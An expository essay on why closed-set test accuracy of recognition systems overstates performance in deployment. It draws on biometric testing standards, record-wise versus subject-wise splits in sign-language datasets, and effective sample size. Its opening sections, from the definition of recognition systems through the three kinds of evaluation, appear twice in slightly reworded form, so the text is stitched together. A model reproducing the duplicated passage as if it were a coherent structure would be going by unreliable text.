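# Closed test sets and open deployment: what reported recognition accuracy supports

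## What a closed test measures and what deployment asks

A recognition system is a computer program that takes in a signal, such as a photograph, a voice recording or a fingerprint, and reports what it shows or whom it came from. Examples include airport gates that check faces, phone keyboards that read handwriting and apps that name a bird from its song. Developers usually sum up the quality of such a system by its accuracy on a test, and other people then read that number as a forecast of how often the system will be right in daily use. How good the forecast is depends on how closely the test matched the use, and a test can match well in one respect and badly in another.

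### Classifiers, accuracy and thresholds

Most recognition systems are classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list called the label set. A learning procedure adjusts the classifier until its answers mostly match the correct labels in a set of examples, the training data. The developers then run it on test data, further examples that they have held back, and measure its accuracy, the fraction it labels correctly. MNIST, for example, is a collection of handwritten digits whose label set runs from 0 to 9. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) put the accuracy of current methods on MNIST at about 99.87%, or roughly 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits.

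Strictly, the count describes those particular test items and nothing else. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate two quantities here. The empirical error is an average over the test set $D_e$:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, accuracy is one minus this test error. The expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, is the same average over the whole population from which the test items came. We can use standard statistics to infer the expected error from the test error if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), from the international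 standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the rule of thumb that 300 independent trials without error support an error rate of 1% or less, with 95% confidence. However many trials there are, they support conclusions only about the population they were drawn from.

Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, which is often not what users want. Take a system that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a face matches a passport. A false positive is a "yes" where the right answer was "no", and a false negative is the reverse. The system says yes only when the score it computes exceeds an operating threshold that somebody has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the extremes with a door that never admits an impostor because it refuses everyone, and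 one that never turns away a legitimate visitor because it admits everyone. Real systems operate between these extremes, at a point that depends on the application. A bank that wants to avoid irritating customers at its cash machines will accept more false positives than the guard of a secure building. A buyer can therefore learn very little from one error rate alone, and ISO/IEC require testers to report the false reject rate alongside the false accept rate at the same settings.

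### Verification and identification

Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from traits such as their faces, voices and fingerprints, has terms for the different questions a system may have to answer. In verification, the user claims an identity and the system compares one new sample with one stored record, as when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking.

An identification system searches a gallery, the set of people whose records it holds, and returns the closest matches, if any, without being given a claimed identity. The difficulty of this one-to-many search depends heavily on who might turn up. A teacher who matches unnamed homework to a class of 28 pupils is doing closed-set identification, because every sheet belongs to one of the 28. Identification is open-set when the person may not be in the gallery. For example, a doorbell camera that announces friends and family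 by name should name nobody when a courier or stranger rings, as many of the callers will be.

The ISO/IEC standard defines a closed-set test as one in which every participant has a record in the database. It also defines two error rates for identification. The false-negative rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right record. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return any record. A closed-set test includes no searches of the second kind, so its false-positive rate is undefined rather than zero. The standard requires reports on identification systems to include both rates, while closed-set results are optional.

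The same distinction applies to classifiers of things other than people. In a closed-set test, every input belongs to one of the classes the system learned. An open-set test also includes inputs from other classes, which the system should reject. This rejection problem has its own theory. Most published accuracy figures for classifiers, including those on MNIST, come from closed-set tests.

### Stored data, staged use and live use

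Tests also differ in how much of the real situation they include. Phillips and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divided biometric tests into three kinds. Mansfield and Wayman adopted this division in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (2002), and it is now part of the ISO/IEC standard.

A technology evaluation runs software on stored data. In the FERET face recognition tests of 1996 and 1997, research groups received one set of face images for development and then had to process 3,816 images that the organisers had withheld. Because the data are fixed, anyone who runs the same software on them should get the same figures. Nearly all machine-learning benchmarks are tests of this kind, and NIST has recently launched a similar programme that tests AI models on blind data.

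In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system, including its camera or scanner, in a setting that imitates the intended one, such as the entrance to a secure room. Human behaviour can therefore affect the results, sometimes greatly. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, describe two tests of hand-shape readers at Sandia National Laboratories. In 1991 the device had an error rate of 0.2% at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects were equally common. In 1993 a nearly identical device had an error rate of 5% at the same threshold. An internal enquiry traced the difference to one volunteer, who had been experimenting privately with hand placement.

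An operational evaluation measures one system at its real site with its real users. It comes closest to what a buyer wants to know but is the hardest kind of evaluation to score, because often nobody knows the right answers. As Wayman and colleagues point out, a legitimate user whom the system rejects can complain, and staff can then correct the record. An impostor whom it accepts won't report the error, so live use can give an estimate of false rejections but not of false acceptances. Few such evaluations have taken place, and only a handful have been published, because operators regard the results as sensitive.

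Mansfield and Wayman wrote in 2002 that the purpose of these tests was to estimate performance in the field. But in 2010, writing with Possolo, they concluded that the three kinds of test measure "incommensurate quantities", and that nobody should be surprised when figures for the same technology vary widely between them. NIST had already been cautious when the USA PATRIOT Act required it to certify technology for checking the identity of visa applicants. It certified accuracy on the datasets in its test but declined to certify that any system met the needs of a government application.

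I think these positions are less far apart than they sound.

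## What a closed test measures and what deployment asks

A recognition system is a computer program that takes in a signal, such as a photograph, a voice recording or a fingerprint, and reports what it shows or whom it came from. Examples include airport gates that check faces, phone keyboards that read handwriting and apps that name a bird from its song. Developers usually summarize the quality of such a system by its accuracy on a test, and other people then read that number as a forecast of how often the system will be right in daily use. The forecast is sometimes good, depending on how closely the test matched the use, but a test can match in one respect and differ greatly in another.

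### Classifiers, accuracy and thresholds

Most recognition systems are classifiers, programs that take an input and return one label from a fixed list, the label set. A learning procedure adjusts the classifier on training data, which are examples with their correct labels, until its answers mostly match those labels. The developers then run it on test data, examples they held back from training. Accuracy is the fraction of test items it labels correctly. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose label set runs from 0 to 9, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) puts the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, or roughly 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits.

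Strictly, the count describes those particular test items and nothing else. Freiesleben and Zezulka separate two quantities here. The empirical error is an average over the test set $D_e$:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, accuracy is one minus this error. The expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, is the same average over the whole population from which the test items came. We can use standard statistics to infer the expected error from the test error if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The international standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC,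 2021) gives the rule of thumb that 300 independent trials without an error support an error rate of 1% or less, with 95% confidence. However many trials there are, the inference applies only to the population they were drawn from.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although some often matter more than others. When a system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a face matches a passport, a false positive is a "yes" where the right answer was "no", and a false negative is the reverse. The system computes a score and answers yes only when the score exceeds a chosen operating threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000) describes the two extremes as a door that refuses everyone, and so never admits an impostor, and a door that admits everyone,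 and so never turns away a legitimate visitor. Real systems fall in between. A bank that wants to avoid irritating customers at its cash machines will accept more false positives than the guard of a secure building. A buyer therefore learns very little from one error rate alone, and ISO/IEC require testers to report the false reject rate alongside the false accept rate at the same settings.

### Verification and identification

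Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from traits such as their faces, voices and fingerprints, has useful terms for the question a system has to answer. In verification, the user claims an identity, and the system compares a new sample with the stored record for that identity. A phone does this when it unlocks for its owner's face.

An identification system is not given a claimed identity. It searches a gallery, the set of people whose records it holds, and returns the closest matches, if any. The difficulty of this one-to-many search depends heavily on whether people outside the gallery might appear. A teacher matching unnamed homework to a class of 28 is doing closed-set identification, because every sheet belongs to one of the 28 pupils. A doorbell camera that announces friends and family by name has to do open-set identification, since many of the people who ring are couriers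 or strangers, and it should name nobody when they do.

ISO/IEC define a closed-set test as one whose participants all have a record in the database. They also define two error rates for identification. The false-negative rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right record. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a record. A closed-set test includes no one from outside the database, so it cannot measure a false-positive rate. The standard requires reports on identification systems to include both rates, while closed-set results are optional.

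The same distinction applies to classifiers that recognize things other than people. In a closed-set test, every input has one of the labels the system learned, while an open-set test also includes inputs that have none of them, which the system should reject. Rejecting such inputs is a problem with its own theory. The MNIST figure comes from a closed-set test because every test image shows a digit.

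### Stored data, staged use and live use

Tests also differ in how much of the real situation they include. Phillips and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divided biometric tests into three kinds. Mansfield and Wayman adopted this division in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (2002), and it is now part of the ISO/IEC standard.

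A technology evaluation runs software on stored data. In the FERET face recognition tests of 1996 and 1997, research groups received one set of face images for development and then had to process 3,816 images that the organisers had withheld. Because the data stay fixed, anyone who runs the same software on them should get the same figures. Nearly all machine-learning benchmarks are tests of this kind, and NIST has recently launched a similar programme that tests AI models on blind data.

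In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system, including its camera or scanner, in a setting that imitates the intended one, such as the entrance to a secure room. Their behaviour therefore affects the results, sometimes greatly. *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, by Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, describes two tests of hand-shape readers at Sandia National Laboratories. In 1991 the device had an error rate of 0.2% at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects were equally common. In 1993 a nearly identical device had an error rate of 5% at the same threshold. An internal enquiry traced the difference to one volunteer, who had been privately experimenting with hand placement.

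An operational evaluation measures one particular system at its real site with its real users. It comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, but it is also the hardest to score because often nobody knows which of the system's decisions were correct. Wayman and colleagues point out that a legitimate user who is turned away can complain, and staff can then correct the record, but an impostor who is let in keeps quiet. Live use can therefore give an estimate of false rejections but not of false acceptances. Few such tests have taken place, and only a handful have been published, because operators regard the results as sensitive.

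Mansfield and Wayman wrote in 2002 that the purpose of technical testing was to estimate performance in the field. In 2010, writing with Possolo, they concluded that the three kinds of test measure "incommensurate quantities", and that nobody should be surprised when figures for the same technology vary widely between them. Before then, when the USA PATRIOT Act required NIST to certify technology for checking the identity of visa applicants, NIST had certified accuracy on the datasets in its test but declined to certify that any system met the needs of a government application. The 2002 and 2010 positions are probably closer than they sound, because a test on stored data can be evidence about the field if someone gives reasons to think the field resembles the data.

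### From the score to the claim

People who rely on a test score usually leave those reasons out. Their argument runs:

> The system scored A on the test, so it will be right about A of the time in use.

The conclusion does not follow without premises that connect the test to the use, and five such premises are enough. In an invented example, a phone app uses the camera to recognize signs from a hand alphabet of 38 signs and types the corresponding letters. Its makers tested it on 3,800 photographs, 100 for each sign, and it got 97% of them right.

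1. Independence: the test items are independent of the training data and of one another. If the same six people posed for the training and the test photographs, the app may have learned their hands along with the signs.
2. Label coverage: every input has a label on the list. When a user scratches an ear in front of the camera, an app that can only choose among 38 signs types a letter anyway.
3. Prevalence: the classes occur in use in the proportions tested. If all the app's mistakes fall on three signs, each of which it misreads 38% of the time, and those three make up 30% of the letters people actually spell, its accuracy drops from 97% to about 89%.
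4. Conditions: the inputs look like the tested ones. The makers photographed hands against a plain wall in daylight, and the user is on a night bus.
5. Task: what the test scores is what the user needs, and the system behaves the same when tested as when used. The test marked single letters in still photographs, while the user wants whole words at conversational speed, from a battery-saving version of the app that nobody tested.

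A little algebra shows where the middle three come in. Let $u$ be the share of inputs in use that have no label on the list, and $r$ the share of those that the system correctly rejects. Among the remaining inputs, let $w_k$ be the share with label $k$, and $a_k$ the system's accuracy on them. Then

$$\text{accuracy in use} = (1-u)\sum_k w_k a_k + u\,r$$

Test accuracy is a similar sum, but it uses the test's own proportions and per-label accuracies and omits $u$. The label coverage assumption is that $u$ is zero, the prevalence assumption is that the $w_k$ match the test's proportions, and the conditions assumption is that the $a_k$ do not change. If one input in five is not a sign and the app never rejects anything, accuracy falls from 97% to 0.8 × 0.97, or just under 78%, even though the app reads letters as well as before. Without independence, the test's own accuracies may be wrong for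 new people, even in the same conditions. This sum is the relevant measure only if the task premise holds.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat inferences from benchmarks in much the same way, drawing on the theory of psychological and educational testing. On their account, a researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions that would make it follow, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. In their view, a failure at one step can be enough to defeat the inference. They divide the conditions differently from the list here. The textbook requirement that all data come from one distribution would, if extended to deployment, cover label coverage, prevalence and conditions together. Separating them is useful because they fail for different reasons and need different fixes. The five premises are sufficient but not necessary,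 because an app might meet easier lighting and harder letters in use and still reach 97% by luck.

The task premise can fail in strange ways. Systems tested on ImageNet, the image collection at the centre of the deep learning boom of the 2010s, had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and the best-known measure counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that, for a street scene labelled "miniature schnauzer", a system could score full marks by guessing that breed along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". A system that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer and some objects plausibly in the scene would score nothing.

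### Ranking and level

ImageNet was a good guide to which systems were better. But a test can rank systems correctly and still give a wrong estimate of how often each will be right.

Phillips and colleagues advise organisers to make a test neither too easy nor too hard, because if it is too easy, every competitor scores close to 100% and the organisers can't tell them apart. This is sensible for a competition, but it means that the absolute scores partly reflect a level of difficulty that the organisers chose to separate the competitors. There is no particular reason to expect deployment to be equally difficult.

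ImageNet provides fairly strong evidence that model rankings hold up on new data. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that claims about rankings have much better support than claims about absolute error rates. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt describes a harder test. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a set of noisy web data made as unlike ImageNet as they could manage, and the ranking was the same.

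The split can also appear within a single test. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on scientists' real requests to AI agents, three AI models scored 1,602 runs. These judges ranked the runs in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, two judges' scores implied that two of the nine competing models reached a mark of 8, while the third's implied that none did. Someone could use these results to choose between the nine models, but not to establish whether any of them met a required mark of 8 for deployment.

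*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts that benchmarks rank models reliably when the models learned from the same data and the tasks are related, but warns against extending this to comparisons between models and people. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, over the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Hardt argues that language models are harder to rank because their developers train them on different and largely unknown slices of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one table, adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders.

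## Small groups of contributors and overlap between training and test

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the same people. Many recognition datasets hold hundreds of recordings from each of a few contributors, who may be signers, speakers or patients. Developers commonly shuffle all the recordings and set aside a random tenth or fifth for testing, which puts nearly every contributor in both the training and test sets, even though no recording is in both. If the system is meant for people who aren't in the dataset, this contributor overlap breaks the independence premise, and the test score will tend to be too high.

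### How a random split lets a model learn people

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with four imaginary people. One healthy person always walks at 1.0 metres per second and the other at 0.4. The two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person supplies ten measurements, and a program is trained to diagnose the disease on a random selection of the forty. When it is tested on a measurement of 0.4, its training data already include several identical measurements, all labelled healthy, so it classifies the new one correctly. It scores 100% because each speed identifies a person whose diagnosis was in the training data. If the program is instead tested on each person in turn after training on the other three, it misclassifies the slower healthy person and the faster patient,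 and its accuracy is about 50%, no better than chance.

The shortcut is less obvious in a sign alphabet, because every contributor makes every sign, so identifying the signer does not reveal the letter. But a model can still learn that one girl tucks in her thumb for a certain letter and that her classmate does not. Photographs from one sitting also share the same clothing, background and lighting.

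A split by contributor removes the shortcut by putting all of each person's recordings in either the training data or the test data. Medical researchers call this a subject-wise split, and they call a random split of the recordings a record-wise split. The same separation should apply to the people who supply the unknown inputs in an open-set test.

To compare record-wise and subject-wise splits, Saeb and colleagues used recordings from smartphones carried by 30 people, who each walked, climbed stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The data consisted of 10,299 snippets of 2.56 seconds each. With a record-wise split, the classifier mislabelled about 2% of snippets, and this hardly changed whether the data came from two people or thirty. With a subject-wise split, it mislabelled 27% when trained on one person and tested on another, and about 7% when trained on 29 people and tested on the thirtieth.

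The 2% error rate correctly measures how well the classifier handles further snippets from people in its training data, but few buyers would ask about that. Saeb and colleagues ran a simulation in which they could generate as many new people as they liked, and compared both estimates with the true error on newcomers. The subject-wise estimate was close, but the record-wise estimate was far too low, especially when the dataset had few people. They also reviewed published studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that almost half had split their data by record.

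### A Bangla alphabet from 36 signers

Sign-language recognition has relied heavily on random splits. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) is unusually informative because it uses both kinds of test. Bangla Sign Language, the main language of deaf people in Bangladesh, has 38 hand signs for the 51 letters of the written alphabet. Ahmed and Syfullah collected 10,874 smartphone photographs of these signs from 36 people: 21 deaf or hard-of-hearing pupils aged 8 to 15, from three special-needs schools, and 15 adult volunteers in their twenties. A senior teacher of the language checked the labels. The photographs have classroom walls, lockers and tiled floors in the background, which makes them more like everyday pictures than most earlier collections.

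Ahmed and Syfullah trained a small neural network, meant to run on a phone, on 8,794 of the photographs, chosen at random. They used another 977 as validation data, to choose which version of the network to keep during training, and tested it on the remaining 1,103. It got 40 wrong, an accuracy of 96.37%. Five training runs from different random starting points averaged 95.72%, so the result did not depend on a lucky starting point.

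If all signers contributed equally, each supplied about eight photographs of each sign. For a typical test photograph, the training data would then have included five or six others of the same person making the same sign.

Next they trained the network from scratch on 30 of the signers and kept the other six for validation and testing. On 1,417 test photographs of these six people, accuracy was 85.18%, which was 11.19 percentage points lower than in the first test. The error rate had quadrupled, from 3.6% to 14.8%. Two of the four signs that the network had recognized perfectly in the first test were now among its five worst, which suggests that it may have learned particular people's versions of those signs.

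They also tried the original network, with no further training, on BdSL-38, a separate public collection of 12,581 photographs that uses the same 38 labels. It got 76.25% right. Two signs that look nearly alike in BdSL-38 account for 284 of its errors, close to a tenth. The same design scored 94.57% when they trained it on BdSL-38 with a random split. The 18-point difference reflects much more than unfamiliar people, because the cameras, backgrounds and signing habits also changed. The result therefore bears on the conditions premise at least as much as on independence.

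Scores reported in earlier work on Bangla signs were much higher. The following table, drawn from Ahmed and Syfullah's review of that work, gives the highest accuracy they list for each dataset whose number of contributors they report.

| Dataset | Contributors | Images | Images per contributor | Highest accuracy listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDSL49 | 14 | 29,490 | 2,106 | 99.92% |
| BdSL47 | 10 | 4,700 | 470 | 98.36% |
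| BAUST Lipi | 15 | 18,000 | 1,200 | 97.28% |
| KU-BdSL | 39 | 1,500 | 38 | 99.86% |
| 36 characters (2021) | 12 | 3,600 | 300 | 99.72% |
| Numerals (2025) | 30 | 300 | 10 | 100% |

The label sets and test methods differ, so the rows cannot be used to rank the systems. The KU-BdSL score also comes from an artificially enlarged version of the dataset, and the 99.72% is accuracy on validation data. Ahmed and Syfullah found that almost all such results came from splits with the same signers in the training and test data. BDSL49 has 49 labels, and each of its 14 signers supplied about 43 photographs per label. A score of 99.92% on a random split of those photographs is weak evidence of how well a system would recognize signs made by someone new.

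### What the 11-point gap measures

Ahmed and Syfullah write that their gap "isolates the effect of signer overlap", and they attribute about a ninth of the original accuracy to recognizing familiar people. Their experiment does not support such an exact conclusion, because the two tests differed in more than signer overlap.

The most obvious change is in the test photographs, which came from all 36 signers in one test and from six in the other. Those six may be harder to read than average. The group mixed young pupils with adults, so the result could depend heavily on how many of the six were children. Holding out a person also holds out the room and light in which that person was photographed. However, Ahmed and Syfullah examined which parts of the image drove the network's answers and found that it relied mostly on the hand, so backgrounds are probably a minor factor.

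The network's performance on its own training data also fell, from 98.56% in the first experiment to 92.19% in the second. One possible cause is the rule for choosing which version of the network to keep. When the validation photographs show people who are not in the training data, the best-scoring version may come from early in training, before the network has fully fitted the training data. This would still be a consequence of splitting by signer, but a separate one from no longer testing the network on signers it was trained on.

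The validation photographs create a smaller problem in the other direction, because they came from the same six people as the test photographs. Ahmed and Syfullah therefore kept the version of the network that happened to suit those six. They call the resulting figure "conservative-leaning", but choosing a network this way tends to make its score too high.

A cleaner experiment would test two networks on the same photographs of the same six people. One network would be trained only on other signers, and the other on an equally large set that included some different photographs of the six. Repeating the split so that everyone takes a turn in the test group would also help. Training took a little over two hours per run on average, so six rounds with six signers each would need about 14 hours of computing.

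### Detection and translation

Other studies of sign language have also found drops, though their size varies a great deal. In *On the Importance of Signer Overlap for Sign Language Detection*, Pal, Huber and colleagues (2023) studied the simpler task of deciding whether a person in a video is signing at all, which conference software needs to highlight whoever is "speaking". In the usual split of the DGS Corpus, a German collection, 89 of the 121 test signers also appeared in the training data. Pal and colleagues trained one model, which was right 89.00% of the time for signers in the training data and 85.29% of the time for new ones.

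For a second collection, Signing in the Wild, earlier researchers had cut YouTube videos into segments of 20 frames, less than a second each, and shuffled the segments. A test segment could therefore come from the moment just after a training segment, so the overlap included clothes, rooms and cameras as well as people. Pal and colleagues got 89.3% accuracy with shuffled segments and 83.7% when they kept each video entirely in either training or test.

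These drops of about 4 and 6 points are smaller than the drop for the Bangla alphabet. The task is easier, and the DGS training data had 243 signers instead of 30, which makes it harder for a model to rely on the quirks of individual signers.

A dataset can be split by contributor only if the contributors can be told apart. Pal and colleagues had no list of names for the DGS Corpus, so they grouped the videos automatically by face, and a check on 25 signers found 24 grouped correctly. For *MS-ASL*, Vaezi Joze and Koller (2018) had used a similar method, with some labelling by hand, to sort 25,513 internet clips of American Sign Language into 222 signers. They put 165 signers in the training data, 37 in validation and 20 in the test. Their best model averaged 81.76% on 100 signs and 57.69% on 1,000. Those scores are far below 99%, although internet videos are also harder to read than posed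 photographs. They compared their dataset with six earlier public ones, which had between 5 and 50 signers, and four of the six did not separate signers between training and test.

The largest drops come from translation, where a system turns a video of signing into a written sentence. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025) retested three published models on PHOENIX14T, a collection of German television weather forecasts with nine signers. They trained each model nine times, holding out a different signer for testing each time. The scores are BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one to four words a translation shares with a human one. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 100.

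| Model | Usual split, with overlap | New signers, average of nine tests | Range across the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 | 2.58 to 5.43 |
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 | 3.59 to 17.30 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 | 7.94 to 13.38 |

All three models did worse on every new signer than on the usual split. A shortage of training data cannot fully explain this, because two of the nine training sets were larger than the usual one and all three models still scored lower with both. The abstract gives only one signer's result for each model, and for GFSLT-VLP it is the worst of the nine, so the averages are a better guide.

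The ranking of the models also changed. SignCL was the best of the three with familiar signers and by far the worst with new ones. For one new signer, it produced nearly the same sentence whatever the video showed: "and now the weather forecast for tomorrow, Saturday the twenty-ninth of November". The ImageNet results gave reason to trust rankings more than absolute scores, but that reasoning does not extend to tests with contributor overlap, because some models benefit from the overlap more than others.

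Splitting by person can also leave the same sentences in both training and test data. Artiaga and colleagues repeated the exercise on CSL-Daily, a Chinese collection in which several signers perform the same sentences. When they held out a signer, between 93% and 100% of that signer's sentences were still in the training data, performed by other people, so a model that had memorized the sentences only had to identify which one was being signed. SignCL's score rose from 22.62 on the usual split to between 35 and 80 on new signers.

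*Isharah-Selfie* (Hasanaath, Aljubran and colleagues, 2026) tested new signers and new sentences separately, using 8,997 selfie videos of Arabic signing by 16 people. It reports word error rate, which is the number of corrections needed to fix the output divided by the length of the correct answer. The best model's error rate was 39.83% on new signers performing sentences from the training data and 68.29% on new sentences from familiar signers. Neither test combined new signers with new sentences, which a phone app would have to handle.

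### How many observations six people provide

Splitting the data cleanly by contributor still leaves the problem of sample size. The rule of thumb about 300 error-free trials requires independent trials, and 300 photographs of three people are not independent. If a signer bends the fingers in an unusual way, the system may misread dozens of that signer's photographs for that reason. The volunteer at Sandia who experimented with hand placement had a similar effect on the test of hand-shape readers.

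The effective sample size puts a number on this. Suppose a test has $n$ items, with $m$ from each contributor. Score each item 1 if the system is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one score. Let $r$ be the correlation between the scores of two items from the same contributor. It is 0 if they have no more in common than items from different people, and 1 if the system always gets a given person entirely right or entirely wrong. Each item shares its contributor with $m-1$ others, so the variance of the total score is $n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the accuracy:

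$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)r] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

The test is therefore only as precise as one with $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent items.

In the Bangla test, 1,417 photographs came from six signers, or about 236 each. Take an $r$ of 0.05 purely as an illustration. It sounds small, but at this level of accuracy it means that signers' individual scores vary with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The formula then gives

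$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1417}{1 + 235 \times 0.05} \approx 111$$

If all 1,417 photographs were independent, the 95% margin of error around 85.18% would be about 2 points either way. With 111 effective photographs, it is about 7 points. More photographs of the same six people would hardly reduce it, because the effective number cannot exceed 6 divided by $r$, which is 120 here. Each new signer would add almost 20 effective photographs.

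The result depends strongly on $r$. An $r$ of 0.01 would give 423 effective photographs and a margin of about 3 points, while an $r$ of 0.1 would give 58 effective photographs and a margin of about 9 points.

Even these margins are rough with only six people. They are calculated as if we knew how much signers differ from one another, but we have to estimate that from six individual scores. The usual correction, Student's t-distribution, widens the 7-point margin to nearly 9. The estimate of the spread is also very uncertain, because six values are compatible with a true standard deviation from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the one observed. The formula also assumes that each person supplies the same number of items and that the six are a random sample of future users. However, these six came from the same schools and volunteer pool as the training signers.

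With the correction and an $r$ of 0.05, the plausible range for accuracy on new signers runs from about 77% to 94%. The original 96.37% lies outside this range, so the drop would be real, but it could be anywhere from 3 points to nearly 20. With an $r$ of 0.1, the range reaches 97%, and this experiment alone could not rule out that the six signers were just difficult. The consistent drops in the other studies make it very likely that overlap inflated the original score, but they do not establish that it did so by 11 points. Ahmed and Syfullah recorded who appears in every photograph, so they could easily narrow down the size of the inflation by publishing each of the six signers' accuracies.

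### Annotators and groups of questions

Researchers building written datasets often hire a small number of annotators to write questions or example sentences, and some annotators write a great many. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets for testing language understanding. Models scored higher when each example came with a code for the person who wrote it, and they could identify the most productive annotators from their writing alone. The models often did worse on examples by annotators who were absent from the training data. Geva and colleagues recommend keeping the test set's annotators out of the training set, which is also the remedy for signers.

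Test questions can also be clustered even when the training and test sets don't overlap. A reading test may include ten questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses this by applying clustered standard errors to language-model tests. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and the clustered version, like the effective sample size, allows for correlation within groups.

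*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones usually reported. A threefold increase makes a test only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions, because precision grows with the square root of the number of questions.

Repeated attempts at one question also form a cluster. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so testers may put each question to a model several times. Ten attempts at each of 100 questions give 1,000 answers, but if the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.6, those answers provide only as much information as about 156 independent ones. *evalci* also notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

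### When the system will know its user

Splitting training and test data by contributor makes sense when a system will be used by people whose data it wasn't trained on, but some systems rarely are. A phone's keyboard learns its owner's handwriting, and a hearing-impaired person might well spend an afternoon training a device that nobody else will use. Such products are meant to adapt to their user, so testing them only on people absent from the training data would give too low a score.

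*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains two reviewers' reservations about subject-wise splits and a response from Saeb and colleagues. Varoquaux advises holding out whatever will be new in use. A tool for diagnosing new patients should be tested on new patients, and a tool for a new hospital on data from a new hospital. But a tool that tracks one patient's condition can be trained on that patient's data, as long as it is tested on later measurements. Saeb and colleagues had drawn the same distinction between diagnosis and prognosis.

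Little also argues that, because people differ so much, holding one out leaves the training data with a different distribution from the test data, so the program may fail for lack of relevant examples. This is true, but the same thing happens when a new person uses the device, so the low score is informative for that use. His other warnings are stronger. Results from a few held-out people vary widely, as the arithmetic for six signers shows. Splitting the data by person also cannot expose every shortcut. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a program can learn to detect age and still do well on people who were not in its training data.

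Kim, Keane and colleagues (2016), in *Lexicon-Free Fingerspelling Recognition from Video*, measured how much recognition of fingerspelling, in which words are spelled letter by letter with the hand, improves when a system is fitted to its user. They filmed four people fingerspelling 3,684 words in American Sign Language and tested several recognizers on each person in turn. Every comparison used the same four people, which avoids one weakness of the Bangla experiment. The error rates below are averages for the recognizer that did best after adaptation. They count wrong, missing and extra letters as a share of the letters in the correct spelling.

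| What the recognizer learned from | Letter error rate |
|---|---|
| The three other signers only | 60.6% |
| The others, plus about 115 words from the user, labelled with spelling only | 30.3% |
| The others, plus the same words with the timing of each letter marked by hand | 17.3% |
| 80% of the user's own recordings | 8.8% |

Kim and colleagues trained a recognizer on three people, and it was close to useless for a fourth. About 115 words from the new user removed more than two thirds of the errors, provided that somebody had marked the timing of each letter. A low error rate on a known user can therefore be accurate, but it describes the system after a particular amount of preparation. A buyer needs to know how much data each user must supply, who will label it, and how well the system performs before then. The tests also shared some words with the training data, and error rates rose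 by 2 or 3 points when the vocabularies were kept separate.

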